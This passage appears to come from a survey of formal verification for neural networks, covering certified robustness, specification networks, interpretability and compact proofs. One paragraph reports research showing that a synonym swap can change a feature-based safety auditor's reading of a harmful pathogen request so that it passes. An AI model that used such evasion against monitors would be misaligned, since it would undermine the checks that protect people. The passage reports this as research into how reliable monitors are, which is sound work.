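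On ImageNet, accuracy falls quickly as the required distance grows. Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two distances, and the one for the larger distance labelled only 41 percent of unaltered pictures correctly. For more than three-quarters of the test pictures, it either gave the wrong label or had no certificate of the required size. Smoothing is an alternative when a probabilistic guarantee is acceptable. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) found that its own method ran 9 to 12 times faster than methods using diffusion models but had lower certified accuracy on ImageNet.

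### Data as specification

Even if certified accuracy were 100 percent, the proofs would not cover how the network labels pictures outside the certified regions. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2023), Geng, Le and colleagues examined whether regions around known examples ever contain new ones. They called the reliance on such regions "data as specification".

Their main data set was MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. For each pair of pictures of the same digit, they measured the largest difference at any pixel. For every digit, even the closest pair differed by much more than 0.05, the largest change that the 2021 verification contest allowed.

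Geng and colleagues reported that regions around the training pictures covered none of the test pictures. One case shows why a better verifier would not help. The training picture nearest to a certain test picture of a 1 was at a distance of 0.53, so a region around it would have to extend that far to include the test picture. But they found an altered version of the training picture, at a distance of 0.2, that the network labelled 8. The claim that the label stays the same up to 0.53 is therefore false, and no sound verifier could prove it.

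They proposed defining the region by what happens inside the network instead. For the digit 1, they ran all the training pictures of a 1 through the network and recorded which ReLU units were active, meaning their output was above zero. They kept the units that were active for at least 99 percent of these pictures and those that were inactive for at least 99 percent, and ignored the rest. They then used a verifier to try to prove that every input with this pattern of active and inactive units receives the label 1.

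The verifier succeeded, with no limit on how far the input could be from any training picture. Of the 1,135 test pictures of a 1, 959 (84 percent) had the pattern. For each of the other digits, between 71 and 82 percent of the test pictures had the corresponding pattern. A looser pattern, using only units that behaved the same way for every training picture of a 1, covered 99 percent of the test pictures of that digit, but inputs with other labels also fitted it.

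This was a real advance on covering no test pictures, but the pattern comes from the same network that is being verified. The proof establishes that the network labels inputs with the pattern as 1, but not that they show a 1. Across all ten digits, 24 of the 10,000 test pictures had the pattern of a digit other than their official label. Geng and colleagues point out that some MNIST pictures are ambiguous even to people.

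The method also did less well on the photographs in CIFAR-10, where the researchers combined the patterns with limits on the pixel changes. At the largest limit, 0.12, they verified three of seven pictures, and ruled out only one particular wrong label for each.

Small regions, rather than activation patterns, remain the usual specification. In 2025, Cordeiro and colleagues noted that the contest language VNN-LIB could not refer to units inside a network, so it could not express Geng and colleagues' patterns. The 2026 results for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet still concern small regions around individual test pictures.

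### Every possible picture

Trying to cover every possible picture, instead of only small regions, raises the problem of how to state what should be proved. Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain this problem in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (DATE 2020), where they study a network from the carmaker Audi that takes a camera image and calculates where the car should go next. One would like to prove that the network never suggests steering hard left when the road bends sharply right, but nobody can write "the road bends sharply right" as a formula over pixels.

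Without that formula, a verifier can let every pixel take any value from 0 to 1 and search for any picture that produces a dangerous output. Cheng and colleagues report that this always yields counterexamples, but that experts reject them because the pictures, some of which have no texture, are too unlike anything a car would encounter.

The verifier is working correctly here, because the claim about all pictures is false. The training pictures were all taken on roads, so they don't determine how the network behaves on other pixel arrays. Engineers could add a counterexample to the training data, but the verifier would probably find another.

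A car should respond safely to a few strange pictures, such as the almost textureless image that a mud-covered lens might produce. But the right response would probably be to report a camera fault, which is a separate requirement from steering correctly around a bend. Cheng and colleagues trained another network to recognise the pictures that the steering requirement should cover.

### What local robustness is good for

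Local robustness is still a necessary condition for many broader safety claims. A network that recognises every stop sign must also recognise a stop sign after its pixel values change by one level. A single counterexample to robustness can therefore refute the broader claim without anyone having to define a stop sign. If two pictures look identical to a person and the network gives them different labels, at least one of the labels is wrong. Similar reasoning applied when the ONCOCIN checker found two different doses for the same patient.

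Certificates are especially useful against deliberate attacks. Brau and colleagues describe how researchers repeatedly propose a defence and show that it works against known attacks, and others then weaken it with a stronger or better-tuned attack. A valid certificate rules this out for all changes within its limit, including those made by attacks that nobody has invented yet. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255, AD-CERT's network labelled 68.4 percent of the test pictures correctly under AutoAttack, and the verifier certified 65.1 percent. A better attack could therefore lower the first figure by at most 3.3 percentage points. The teacher scored 72.4 percent under AutoAttack but had almost no certificates, so the proofs barely limit how far a better attack could lower its score.

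This protection holds only if the attacker stays within the limit. An attacker who can alter a digital image only slightly before it reaches the network is confined to it, but tape on a stop sign can exceed it. Certificates are less useful against accidents. Brau and colleagues note that small changes capable of misleading a network rarely arise by chance. Rain and glare usually change the picture by far more than the certificate allows.

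## Using other networks to define the missing concepts

Nobody has a formula that picks out exactly the pictures of stop signs, so several groups have used a trained network instead.

### A second network as the definition

Xie and colleagues start with a driving network f, which takes a picture x from the front camera and chooses between "left", "right", "accelerate" and "decelerate". They propose training another network, g, only to recognise stop signs. The requirement is then:

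if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

They call g a specification network. The requirement now mentions only two networks and their outputs, so a verifier can work on it.

The verifier searches for a counterexample as before, but it writes down the conditions for every unit of both networks and gives both the same input x. A counterexample is a picture for which g outputs "yes" and f outputs some other command. The solver treats the units of both networks the same way.

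Suppose a picture were a single number x from 0 to 1, measuring how much red it contains. The detector g outputs "yes" when ReLU(x − 0.6) is above zero, and f brakes when ReLU(x − 0.5) is above zero. A violation would need x to be above 0.6 and no higher than 0.5, which is impossible, so the requirement is proved.

Xie and colleagues added this method to Marabou, an existing verifier, and tried it on small networks that classify traffic signs and handwritten digits, not on braking. For traffic signs, they shrank photographs to 16 by 16 pixels and checked whether a classifier always gives the label c when a detector trained only for c outputs "yes". The classifier had 36 ReLUs and the detector had 15. They tested ten kinds of sign with five pairs of networks each, and the verifier proved the requirement in all 50 cases. For handwritten digits, it found counterexamples to the same requirement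 in every case but one, where it ran out of time.

These 50 proofs were the only ones in 2,200 tasks. Some of the other tasks checked whether two networks of different designs always give nearly the same output, and all of these ended in a counterexample. Xie and colleagues point out that they had not trained the networks to meet any of the requirements. They believe that the low resolution of the traffic-sign pictures explains the successes. However, a detector that never answered "yes" would also make the requirement true, whatever the classifier did, and the paper gives no accuracy figures to rule this out.

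A specification network can also exclude unrealistic pictures. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. It usually reconstructs inputs poorly when they are unlike its training data, so a small reconstruction error suggests a realistic picture. When Xie and colleagues required a digit classifier to be confident about every possible input, none of the counterexamples they found looked close to a real digit, and many were random noise. When they limited the requirement to pictures that an autoencoder could reconstruct well, the counterexamples were much more meaningful and so more useful to an engineer.

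### Generating the runway

One can use a network that produces realistic pictures and let the proof range over its inputs, instead of testing whether a picture is realistic. Katz, Corso and colleagues did this in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) for a Cessna taxiing along a runway in a flight simulator. (Sydney Katz, who led this study, is not the Guy Katz who led the work on Reluplex.) A network steers the aircraft using pictures from a camera on the wing. The group wanted to prove that the aircraft never leaves the runway and that the network guides it towards the centre.

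Both requirements concern the aircraft's position, but the steering network receives only 128 pixel values. The group therefore trained a generator that draws the runway from four numbers:

- p, the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line;
- θ, the angle between its heading and the runway;
- two further numbers between −1 and 1, which account for other differences between pictures, such as how much of a painted dash is visible.

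The generator learned from 10,000 simulator pictures of a 200-metre stretch of runway. Feeding its output into the steering network gives one combined network with four inputs. The steering network estimates p and θ from the picture, and a fixed formula turns the estimates into a steering angle, φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

The proof then proceeds in four steps:

1. Divide all the possible combinations of p and θ into small rectangular cells.
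2. For each cell, use a verifier to find the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated picture could lead to.
3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could be in one time step later. In a step of length Δt, p changes by vΔt·sin θ and θ by (v/L)Δt·tan φ, where v is the speed (5 metres per second) and L is the distance between the front and back wheels (5 metres).
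4. Mark every cell that lies off the runway, then every cell from which the aircraft might reach a marked one, and repeat until no more cells need marking.

An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell cannot leave the runway. A marked cell may also be safe, because steps 2 and 3 can include movements that never happen. Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and gets close to the centre within a few seconds. The result covers an entire journey and is stated in metres and degrees, which a person can check.

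The proof holds only for pictures that the generator can produce. To estimate how much this leaves out, the group calculated how far each training picture was from the closest picture the generator could draw. One generator they tried showed signs of mode collapse, meaning that its pictures varied too little. A poor generator like this can make a proof easier to obtain, because the steering network has fewer different pictures to handle.

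The proof also required drastic simplification. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) describes how the group reduced colour pictures of 200 by 360 pixels (216,000 values) to greyscale ones of 8 by 16 pixels, and replaced their original generator with a smaller network that imitates it. The combined network had only 528 ReLUs.

A generator can also describe a change to an existing picture, such as fog. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) requires a picture's label to stay the same for every altered version that a generator can produce when its inputs vary by at most δ. The researchers tested slanted digits from MNIST and foggy photographs from CIFAR-10. Fog can change nearly every pixel by a large amount, so a proof of this requirement can cover pictures far outside the small regions of local robustness.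 But δ is in the generator's own units, so somebody has to look at the generated pictures to see how thick the fog is at, say, 0.1.

### Concepts taken from captions

A requirement can also concern the reasons for a network's answer. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, give this example:

if f(x) = "truck", then wheels(x) > ears(x).

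This means that whenever the classifier answers "truck", the concept of wheels should be more strongly present than the concept of ears. The strength of a concept is measured with CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions. CLIP turns both pictures and text into lists of numbers, and training makes a picture's list point in nearly the same direction as its caption's list. Averaging the lists for several captions that mention wheels gives a direction for "wheels". The strength of the concept in a picture is the cosine of the angle between the picture's list and that direction.

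If each list had only two numbers, "wheels" might be (1, 0) and "ears" (0, 1). A picture represented by (3, 1) would have a strength of about 0.95 for wheels and 0.32 for ears, so it would meet the requirement.

A proof that included all of CLIP's image network as well as the classifier would be very large. Mangal and colleagues therefore translate the classifier's internal numbers z into CLIP's with the formula Mz + d. They choose the matrix M and the constants d so that the result matches CLIP's numbers as closely as possible on a set of training pictures. The verifier then works directly with z and can leave out the many layers that calculate z from pixels. They demonstrate the method on a ResNet that sorts photographs into ten classes, a much larger kind of classifier than Xie and colleagues used.

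This method doesn't require anyone to label pictures of wheels, but the proof relies on two approximations. CLIP's direction for "wheels" might also respond to roads, and the translation might be inaccurate for pictures unlike those used to fit it. Other researchers look for concepts in the network's own activity, for example with sparse autoencoders.

### When the detector misses the sign

Suppose somebody sprays paint over a stop sign, which lowers x to 0.4 in the one-number example. The detector outputs "no", so the formula requires nothing and is true for this picture. The driving network doesn't brake, because its own threshold is 0.5, so the car drives past the stop sign even though the proof is valid.

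The other methods can fail in the same way. A proof about the runway doesn't cover snow if the generator cannot produce images of snow. A truck can meet the requirement about wheels because CLIP responded to the road. A detector can also make the requirement too strict. If g mistakes a red advertisement for a stop sign, the formula requires the car to brake for the advertisement.

This is arguably a regress. Proving that g finds every stop sign would again require a definition of a stop sign, and using a third network to check g would only move the problem to that network. The two networks may also make the same mistakes. If each misses 20 of 1,000 signs, a verifier can expose all of f's mistakes when the networks miss different signs, but none when they miss the same ones. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data, and preferably giving it a different design, but this doesn't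 guarantee different mistakes, because a badly defaced sign may be hard for any network to recognise.

If engineers trust g, they can satisfy the formula more simply by installing g in the car and writing an ordinary line of code that brakes whenever g outputs "yes". The requirement then holds without any proof about f.

The best argument that the method is an improvement is that a regulator could test g once instead of testing each new version of f. Once a verifier has proved the formula, f must brake for every sign that g detects. On any set of pictures, f therefore brakes for at least as large a share of the signs as g detects. If a regulator found that g detects 99.9 percent of the signs in a large and varied collection, every driving network with a proof against g would brake for at least 99.9 percent of them. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators, or certification bodies such as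 Germany's TÜV, could supply the specification networks.

A hand-written limit, such as the 1,500 feet in the collision-avoidance property, can be wrong too. But an expert can dispute it just by reading it, whereas the only practical way to question g is to test it.

For stop signs, then, the method helps engineers organise their testing better, but they still depend on tests. It also works only for networks small enough to verify together. The case for the runway generator is stronger, because the aircraft's position and heading have clear meanings and the proof covers more possible journeys than anyone could test. A line of code in the aircraft could not provide that assurance. Engineers still need to test the generator's pictures against real ones, however.

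### From metres to network inputs

Even when every quantity has a name, engineers usually rescale the inputs before giving them to the network, so they have to translate a requirement about metres into one about the rescaled numbers. This is the simplest part of the embedding gap, the difficulty of connecting a property that people understand with a property of lists of numbers.

*Vehicle* illustrates it with a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a changing crosswind. A small network corrects the car's sideways movement using the current and previous readings of a position sensor. The aim is to prove that the car never leaves the road if the wind speed changes by at most 1 per unit of time and the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25. A proof about the car's motion shows that the following requirement on the network is enough:

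if the current reading s and the previous reading t are both between −3.25 and 3.25, then −1.25 < f(s, t) + 2s − t < 1.25.

The network, however, receives numbers between 0 and 1 that stand for positions between −4 and 4 metres, so a reading s becomes a = (s + 4)/8 and t becomes b = (t + 4)/8. The limits of −3.25 and 3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625. Substituting s = 8a − 4 and t = 8b − 4 turns the second part of the requirement into

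2.75 < y + 16a − 8b < 5.25,

where y is the network's output. This is the form the verifier needs, but a road engineer would not recognise 2.75 or 5.25, and a mistake in either could easily go unnoticed.

In the Vehicle language, engineers write the requirement once, in metres, along with the rule for rescaling. The Vehicle program derives the version for the verifier. It also exports the result to Agda, an interactive theorem prover, where the proof about the car's motion can use it. If somebody retrains the network, the program detects that the file has changed, and the combined proof no longer passes.

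Vehicle can also turn the requirement into a penalty during training, although this does not guarantee that the finished network will meet it. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, compared several such penalties on small images. One requirement was that a network that misclassifies an item of clothing or footwear should still place it in the right group. Marabou verified that networks trained with their new penalty met this requirement for 97.4 percent of the test cases. For robustness on handwritten digits, the average was only 46.0 percent and the results varied widely, compared with zero for networks trained without a penalty.

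CAISAR, the platform that Alberti and colleagues describe, adds rescaling to the network as extra layers, so the verifier receives a network that accepts inputs in feet and radians. This made the proofs harder. When Alberti and colleagues tested ten ACAS Xu properties on one network each, the verifier PyRAT proved six in the rescaled units but only two in the original ones, and ran out of time on the rest. The Python version of Marabou reported counterexamples to three properties that should have had none.

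CAISAR can also merge several networks into one, which is necessary for checking a requirement like the one for stop signs. In one test, Alberti and colleagues tried to check whether two networks with five inputs always give outputs within 0.125 of each other, but every verifier ran out of time.

Alberti and colleagues say that CAISAR bridges the embedding gap, while *Vehicle* lists it among the tools that do not. The disagreement is partly about what the term covers. Both tools connect requirements in ordinary units to the network, but Vehicle also connects the result to a proof about the surrounding program. Neither tool defines a stop sign. *Vehicle* acknowledges that the Vehicle language is hard to apply to vision and text, because those fields lack clear criteria for a correct answer.

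### A drug dose with named inputs

The criteria are clearer in one medical case. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) uses Vehicle to verify a network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. The network chooses a dose every 12 hours based on five inputs: the drug's current concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. Its two hidden layers have 128 and 64 ReLUs.

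In their model of the body, the concentration rises after a dose, reaches a peak and then falls. The height of the peak is the dose multiplied by a constant K, which depends on how quickly the patient absorbs and eliminates the drug. The requirement on the network N is:

c + K·N(c, temperature, white cells, age, weight) ≤ C_safe,

where c is the current concentration and C_safe is the highest safe one. It must hold for every c from 0 to C_safe, temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C, white cell counts from 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre, ages from 18 to 89 and weights from 50 to 100 kilograms. Suppose C_safe is 20, c is 14 and K is 0.02 per milligram. The next dose may then raise the concentration by at most 6, so it must not exceed 300 milligrams.

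Marabou can check this requirement because K is a fixed number for each patient. Sirman and colleagues used Rocq, another interactive theorem prover, to show that meeting the requirement at every dose keeps the patient safe indefinitely. If the concentration is safe when the network chooses a dose, the requirement keeps it safe at the new peak. By the next dose, the effect of all the earlier ones is falling, so the concentration is still safe and the same argument applies. A verifier that followed the patient one dose at a time could cover only a limited period.

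A physician can dispute any of these limits, as she could in MYCIN. She might also dispute the model of the body, which assumes that patients swallow the drug. Doctors normally give vancomycin by drip for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. Also, Rocq accepts Marabou's result without checking it, so a mistake in Marabou or Vehicle could invalidate the proof's conclusion.

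The requirement also does not ensure that the treatment works. A network that always prescribed a tiny dose would satisfy it and leave the infection untreated. Sirman and colleagues trained their network on 50 simulated patients, whose doses came from a rule-based program, and did not evaluate how well it treats patients.

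## Whether the inside of a network offers parts a proof can use

The vancomycin proof treats the dosing network as a single part, and Marabou analyzes the network's 192 ReLUs together. A much larger network would be easier to verify if people could divide it into parts, as they do with large programs.

### One lemma, used three times

Suppose a program has to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. It calls a function, larger(a, b), whose contract is to return the larger of its two inputs:

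p = larger(a, b), q = larger(c, d), result = larger(p, q).

By the contract, p is at least as large as a and b, q is at least as large as c and d, and the result is at least as large as p and q. The result is therefore at least as large as all four inputs. It is also one of them, because the function always returns one of its inputs. This proof uses the contract as a lemma three times, and it would remain valid for any new code inside the function that met the contract. Checking the contract on every pair takes 64 × 64 = 4,096 runs, while checking the whole program on every input would take 64⁴, or about 16.8 million.

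A small network can replace this function. On inputs between 1 and 10, Bollig's second network returns the larger one with an error between −0.006 and 0.063. Three copies of it should give a result within about 0.13 of the true maximum, because the errors from the two stages can add up. But for the inputs 1 and 10, the network returns about 10.04, so the last copy might receive an input outside the range its contract covers. To guarantee the 0.13 bound, someone would first have to prove the contract for a slightly wider range.

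An engineer who connects three networks like this knows what each one is for. When a network is trained as a whole, nobody gives its units or layers separate jobs, so researchers have to look for such jobs afterwards.

### Units and directions

A network's individual units are the obvious candidates for parts a proof could use, but Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe many units in language models as polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated kinds of input.

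A single unit can respond to several features even when the network keeps those features perfectly separate. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, usually as a direction across many units. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example with two features and two units. If the network stores feature A as (1, 0) and feature B as (0, 1), each unit stands for one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees turns A into (0.71, 0.71) and B into (−0.71, 0.71), so both units respond to both features. The network has lost no information, and anyone who knew the two directions could rotate them back. But someone who studied the first unit alone would find only that it rises with A and falls with B.

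Directions are therefore better candidates for parts than units are. They would be easy to use if they were always at right angles, as in this example. But a layer with two units has room for only two directions at right angles, and a network may need to represent many more features than it has units.

### Three features in two numbers

Superposition is the storing of more features than there are units, so that features share units and interfere. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the hypothesis that networks do this by using directions that are almost at right angles. With two units, three directions can't come close to that, but they can be 120 degrees apart:

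w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

If the features have strengths x₁, x₂ and x₃, the network stores the two numbers

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃.

To read feature i, it computes ReLU(wᵢ · h), where the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results.

| Features with strength 1 | Stored numbers | Readings for features 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
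| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, the sums for the other two are −0.5, which the ReLU replaces with zero, so all three readings are exact. When features 1 and 2 are both active, each halves the other's reading. When all three are active, they cancel completely, leaving the same stored numbers as when no feature is active, so no way of reading those numbers could recover the features.

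*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found arrangements like this triangle, as well as pentagons and tetrahedrons, in small trained ReLU networks, but left open how far the findings apply to real networks.

The code works well if the features are rarely active together. Suppose each feature is active in 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others. Two or more are active in about 3 of every 10,000 inputs, so a test on 1,000 random inputs would probably find no mistake. A proof has to cover those inputs too. The contract for the first reading would be "the reading equals x₁, provided that features 2 and 3 are inactive". Anyone who used it as a lemma would have to show that the features never occur together, which is a claim about the world, like the declaration that MALE and PREGNANT are incompatible, which EVA needed. An attacker could also look for an input that activates two or more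 features.

Researchers call the part of a network that does a particular job a circuit. Circuits can share weights, just as features share units. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) calls it highly unlikely that the circuits in real models use entirely separate weights, because that would limit how many circuits a network could hold. If two circuits share weights, a proof about one may have to account for what the other does.

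### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate the features again. It takes the list h of activities at some layer, turns it into a much longer list f, and then tries to rebuild h from f:

f = ReLU(Wh + b), h′ = Vf + c.

Training adjusts W, b, V and c so that h′ is close to h and most entries of f are zero. Each entry of f is a candidate feature, and the corresponding column of V is its direction. Another language model usually labels the features by summarising the texts that activate them. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released Gemma Scope, a collection of these autoencoders for every layer of two of Google's open language models.

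In the triangle example, an autoencoder with three entries in f could find the three directions. Given the stored numbers (0.5, 0.87), it would calculate strengths of 0.5 and 0.5 and rebuild only (0.25, 0.43), half the original values. With a fourth entry, it could treat that combination as a separate feature and rebuild it exactly. We can't tell from the stored numbers alone whether the network has three features or four.

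*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested whether good reconstruction means that an autoencoder has found the right features. On artificial data whose true features were known, three of the four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. The paper also used activity from real models to compare ordinary autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were restricted to random values. The random versions' features were nearly as interpretable as the ordinary ones (0.87 against 0.90) and worked about as well for editing a model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

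The features also depend on the random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same part of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B and found that only 30 percent of the features were shared across seeds. They conclude that these features are a useful way to divide up a network's activity, but not a complete list of the features it actually uses.

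Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a more favourable account in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They found that the features that reappear from seed to seed carry most of the information that matters for reconstruction and the model's predictions. Those that don't reappear have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare details of wording. Different seeds can also recover the same small group of dimensions but divide it into different features, much as two people might draw different axes on the same sheet of paper. A proof might be able to use the whole group as a part, but it would be hard to give the group a meaningful label in a specification.

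Results in practical monitoring are mixed. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that included several people who had worked on Gemma Scope, used sparse autoencoders to try to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are weighted sums of a model's activities fitted to labelled examples, and the team gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that autoencoders sometimes beat simpler methods on individual data sets, but that adding them to a combination of simpler methods did not consistently improve its performance. The paper doesn't rule out that autoencoders are useful for other tasks.

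### A contract for each layer of a language model

A safety auditor might use the features to decide which requests to block. In an example from Ladner and Althoff, a request activates features about cultivating a pathogen. After someone replaces a word with a synonym, the most active features concern workplace culture, and the auditor lets the request through.

Ladner and Althoff measured how often this happens by comparing the 20 most active features before and after a change to the sentence. When they replaced one word with the most disruptive synonym they could find, about 11 of the 20 features stayed the same in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and 17 or 18 in the newer Gemma 2 2B. When another model rephrased the sentence, the figures fell to about 5 and 14. The autoencoders account for only part of this, because GPT-2 itself predicted a different next token after 21 percent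 of the single-word changes.

These tests show only the worst changes the researchers found. To get a guarantee, they drew a continuous region around the activities that various synonyms produce at one layer, then used a verifier to bound the difference between the layer's activity and the autoencoder's reconstruction everywhere in that region. Training an autoencoder to keep this bound small reduced it by about 90 percent at one layer of GPT-2. Even so, the verifier could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that they would stay in the top 20.

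Ladner and Althoff want to extend these guarantees to a whole language model by giving each block of layers a contract, under which any input in one specified box must produce an output in another. The contracts fit together if each block's output box lies inside the next block's input box, the condition that failed when Bollig's network returned 10.04. The plan is not yet feasible. At layer 6 of GPT-2, for example, the region they can handle is about five times too small.

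If this worked, it would make large proofs more feasible, because a verifier could deal with one block at a time. But the contracts would describe ranges of numbers, so someone would still have to express "harmful request" in those terms. An autoencoder that matched the network closely could help, but Ladner and Althoff point out that it might lack a feature for the dangerous property.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms that search a vision network for a smaller circuit and use a verifier to prove that the circuit agrees with the full network throughout a region of inputs. This proof gives the circuit a kind of contract, but only for that region.

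### Proving that a transformer finds the maximum

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the steps a network carries out from its weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the field as still largely qualitative and dependent on human judgement. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a stricter test of an explanation, which is whether it shortens a proof of the network's performance. A compact proof is shorter than checking every input because it uses an understanding of how the network computes.

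They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention layer, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92 percent of the time on average. The aim was to prove a statement of the form:

the network's accuracy over all 64⁴ sequences is at least b.

This claim covers every possible input, unlike a robustness certificate for one picture. Running the network on all 16.8 million sequences proves the claim with b equal to the exact accuracy, but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. Each additional number in the sequence would multiply the number of operations by more than 64.

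Gross and colleagues looked for a shortcut in the weights and found that the network attends more to larger numbers, then copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. For the sequence 20, 22, 23, 25, about 90 percent of the attention therefore goes to 25, and 25 gets the highest score.

The first saving comes from how attention combines the numbers. Take the sequence 50, 20, 30, 10 and ignore the order of the numbers for now. Apart from a scaling factor that can't change which answer wins, each number adds a fixed amount to 50's lead over a given wrong answer. If c(20) is the amount that 20 adds, the lead is

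c(50) + c(20) + c(30) + c(10).

This is the average of c(50) + 2c(20) + c(10) and c(50) + 2c(30) + c(10). So if the network is right about 50, 20, 20, 10 and about 50, 30, 30, 10, it must also be right about the original sequence. The proof only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers, and it assumes the worst order. With ten numbers instead of four, it would take only about six times as much computation.

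Shorter proofs don't check every combination of three numbers. For example, they treat all numbers well below the maximum alike and assume the network always receives the worst of them. The table gives average results for some of the 102 methods the group tried.

| Method | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
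| Avoid combinations of three numbers | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without regrouping the sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Avoid combinations of three numbers and simplify the attention calculation | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

Regrouping the sums doubled the accuracy proved with about the same amount of computation. For example, y and 10 − y always add up to 10, but if y lies between 0 and 10, adding their separate minimums gives 0 + 0 = 0. Moving the −y from the second part to the first before finding the minimums gives 0 + 10 = 10. Interval limits had the same weakness in the network with two ReLUs.

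A mistaken explanation can't make these proofs false. The calculation uses the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out, so a poor explanation only lowers the accuracy that the proof guarantees. Gross and colleagues found that, with proofs of the same length, they could prove higher accuracy for networks whose weights fitted the explanation more closely.

### Small errors that nobody can explain

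The bounds get worse partly because the explanation is never exact. The network computes its attention scores by multiplying several matrices. In the product, the component that represents "attend to larger numbers" is about 620 times as large as the next one, so replacing the product with that component causes only a small error. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying would take less computation, but the proof must then assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof can guarantee only a trivial accuracy.

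Suppose the correct answer leads by 2 points, but the explanation leaves out 1,000 small terms, each equal to either 0.01 or −0.01. If their signs are unrelated, the terms mostly cancel and their sum is usually between about −0.3 and 0.3, so the network is almost always right. A proof has to allow for all the signs being the same, which would give a sum of 10 and could change the answer. To rule this out, the proof must either calculate every term, which makes it longer, or use an explanation of why the terms cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks no short explanation exists, because the errors cancel for no particular reason. They consider this a key obstacle to extending their method.

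### Addition and permutations

Gross and colleagues left out the feed-forward layers that most transformers have. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied such a layer in a network that adds two numbers and starts again from 0 at 59, as a clock does at 12. Earlier researchers had described what goes into and comes out of the layer, but not how its 512 ReLUs do the calculation. Yip and colleagues found that the units together approximate an integral:

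∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π and k is a multiple of 2π/59. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum of a and b. Each unit contributes one rectangle, and the rectangles together approximate the area under the curve.

This explanation let them put an upper limit on the error of the approximation without trying every pair of numbers. The limit was 48 to 70 percent, depending on k, while the actual error was 3 to 5 percent. The proof allows for bad placements of the rectangles that don't occur in the network. It also covers only the approximation, not how often the network adds correctly, though all the networks gave the right answer for every pair.

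*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applied compact proofs to a dispute over how neural networks combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a set of objects. Two groups of researchers had examined such networks and given different explanations. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the 120 permutations of five objects and developed a third explanation.

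Their proof first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. This network is symmetric, so running it once shows how far the correct answer leads for all 14,400 pairs of permutations. The proof then sets an upper bound on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the correct answer leads by 5 points in the idealised network and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right.

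For 45 of the 100 networks, this proved an accuracy of at least 95 percent. For about half, it proved nothing. Many of these turned out not to work as the explanation described, so the failed proofs had exposed a real gap in the researchers' understanding. A proof based on one of the earlier explanations guaranteed only 0 percent accuracy for every network. Wu and colleagues caution that this is not strong evidence against that explanation, because they may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions when turning it into a proof.

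The new proofs took an average of 0.75 seconds, but trying every pair took only 2.2 seconds, so the proofs weren't needed to establish the accuracy of these networks. They are evidence that understanding a network can shorten a proof, but weaker evidence that it will do so for a network too large to test exhaustively. The tasks also avoid the problem of specification, because the largest of four numbers and the combination of two permutations have exact definitions.

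### Estimates instead of proofs

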